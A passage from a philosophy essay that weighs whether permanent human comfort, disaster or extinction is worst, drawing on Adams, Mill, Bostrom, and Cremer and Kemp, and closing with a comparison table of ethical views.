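Robert Adams, an American philosopher, gave a reason to care about humanity's future that doesn't depend on adding up lives. In a 1989 passage that Bostrom quotes, Adams describes that future as a vast shared project, or a network of overlapping projects. It includes the search for knowledge, the growth of the arts, the effort to build a fairer and more peaceful society, and the hopes people have for their children and grandchildren. He thinks we owe this project some loyalty. He also thinks the shape of human history, like the shape of a single life, matters beyond how well people are doing at any one time.

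Extinction ends the whole project, while an endless plateau ends only parts of it. On the plateau, nobody will explain dark matter or write a new kind of music, but parents will still raise children and hope those children will raise their own. A disaster that kills most people interrupts nearly everything, though the survivors' descendants may finish what others began. Adams's view clearly makes extinction the worst of the three outcomes, but it doesn't settle whether endless comfort is worse than a disaster followed by recovery, because that depends on which parts of the project we value most.

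This seems the most natural explanation of why a permanent plateau would be sad. A physicist can be sorry that people will never understand dark matter without believing that she owes something to 10¹⁶ unborn people, or that her contented great-grandchildren will be badly off.

Mill believed that much of what makes human progress valuable could continue without economic growth. In *Principles of Political Economy* (1848), he thought that the stationary state, in which wealth and population stop growing, would on the whole be a considerable improvement on the Britain of his day. Earlier economists had dreaded such a state, and Adam Smith had called it dull. Mill disliked a society in which people got ahead by "trampling, crushing, elbowing, and treading on each other's heels". He argued that the best condition was one in which nobody is poor, nobody wants to be richer, and nobody fears that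 others will push past them.

Mill argued that people in a stationary state could keep improving their minds, morals and society, and might do it better because they would no longer spend their energy on getting rich. He expected useful inventions to continue, but thought they would shorten the working day instead of increasing wealth.

People in Mill's stationary state are comfortable but not passive. The idea is a good answer to anyone who thinks a society without growth must be a failure, but it is not a defence of people who have stopped trying to do anything difficult. In *On Liberty*, eleven years later, Mill warned that a people could become "stationary" for thousands of years once custom had made everyone alike, as he believed had happened in China. He was badly wrong about Chinese history, but the example shows that he feared the kind of stagnation in which people stop thinking for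 themselves.

### Whose idea of the future?

Cremer and Kemp argue that anyone who counts a plateau as an existential catastrophe is assuming a particular ideal, which they call the "techno-utopian approach". It has three parts. Transhumanism is the view that there is value in people becoming more than human. Total utilitarianism is the view that we should produce as much well-being as possible. Strong longtermism is the view that, in at least some situations, we should choose whatever is expected to be best for the distant future.

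Cremer and Kemp doubt that many people accept this combination. In one survey they cite, 23.6 per cent of philosophers identified with consequentialism, the family of theories that includes utilitarianism, and only some of those would be total utilitarians. They agree that an unpopular view may still be true, but they worry that a small group would decide for everyone which risks are worth taking. Someone who thinks humanity's potential lies in new technology will see slower progress as a danger, while others may be more afraid of the technology itself.

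The charge works well against the claim that permanent comfort is almost as bad as extinction, since that claim needs something like the total view and a vast future in space. It is weaker against the more modest claim that permanent comfort would be a serious loss, because Adams's shared project is neither utilitarian nor transhumanist, and a perfectionist could reach that conclusion by considering only the people who live on the plateau.

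Bostrom also has an argument that doesn't require us to agree on an ideal. Since we may be confused about what is valuable, he thinks we should preserve and improve our ability to find out, and to act on what we learn. He imagines a genie who offers humanity any future it wants. Even if everyone agreed on a wish, they might choose a future that looked perfect to them but was dismally flawed. People might wish for permanent comfort, for example.

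This argument seems right, but it is an argument against permanence, not comfort. If people spend 300 years at ease and keep their libraries, their curiosity and their freedom to change course, they can still correct the mistake. The argument also gives us a reason to avoid extinction, which leaves nobody to reconsider anything, and to be careful with technologies that might cause it. Cremer and Kemp add that people can't keep every option open, because good futures conflict. For example, keeping the option of settling space may mean accepting risks that threaten the option of living quietly on Earth.

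In the table, the disaster kills 99 per cent of people and the survivors' descendants recover completely. In every row, a developing future is safe enough to last.

| View | 300-year plateau | Endless plateau | Disaster, then recovery | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total view, with a vast future in space | A trivial delay | Almost as bad as extinction | A small loss in the long run | Worst |
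| Total view, with a future only on earth | A trivial delay | A loss that depends on how much better life could have been | A small loss in the long run | Worst by far |
| Bounded view with a low limit | Almost no loss | Possibly close to the best | Almost no loss in the long run | Worst by far |
| Person-affecting view | Little harm, unless progress would have saved the living | The same as the 300-year plateau | Terrible | Slightly worse than the disaster |
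| Priority for preventing suffering | Good, but what follows may be worse | Among the best | Very bad | Very bad if violent, possibly the best if painless |
| Adams's shared project | An interruption | The end of some projects | A grave interruption | The end of every project |
| Mill's ideal of improvement | Three wasted centuries | A permanent waste | Terrible, but improvement resumes | The end of all improvement |
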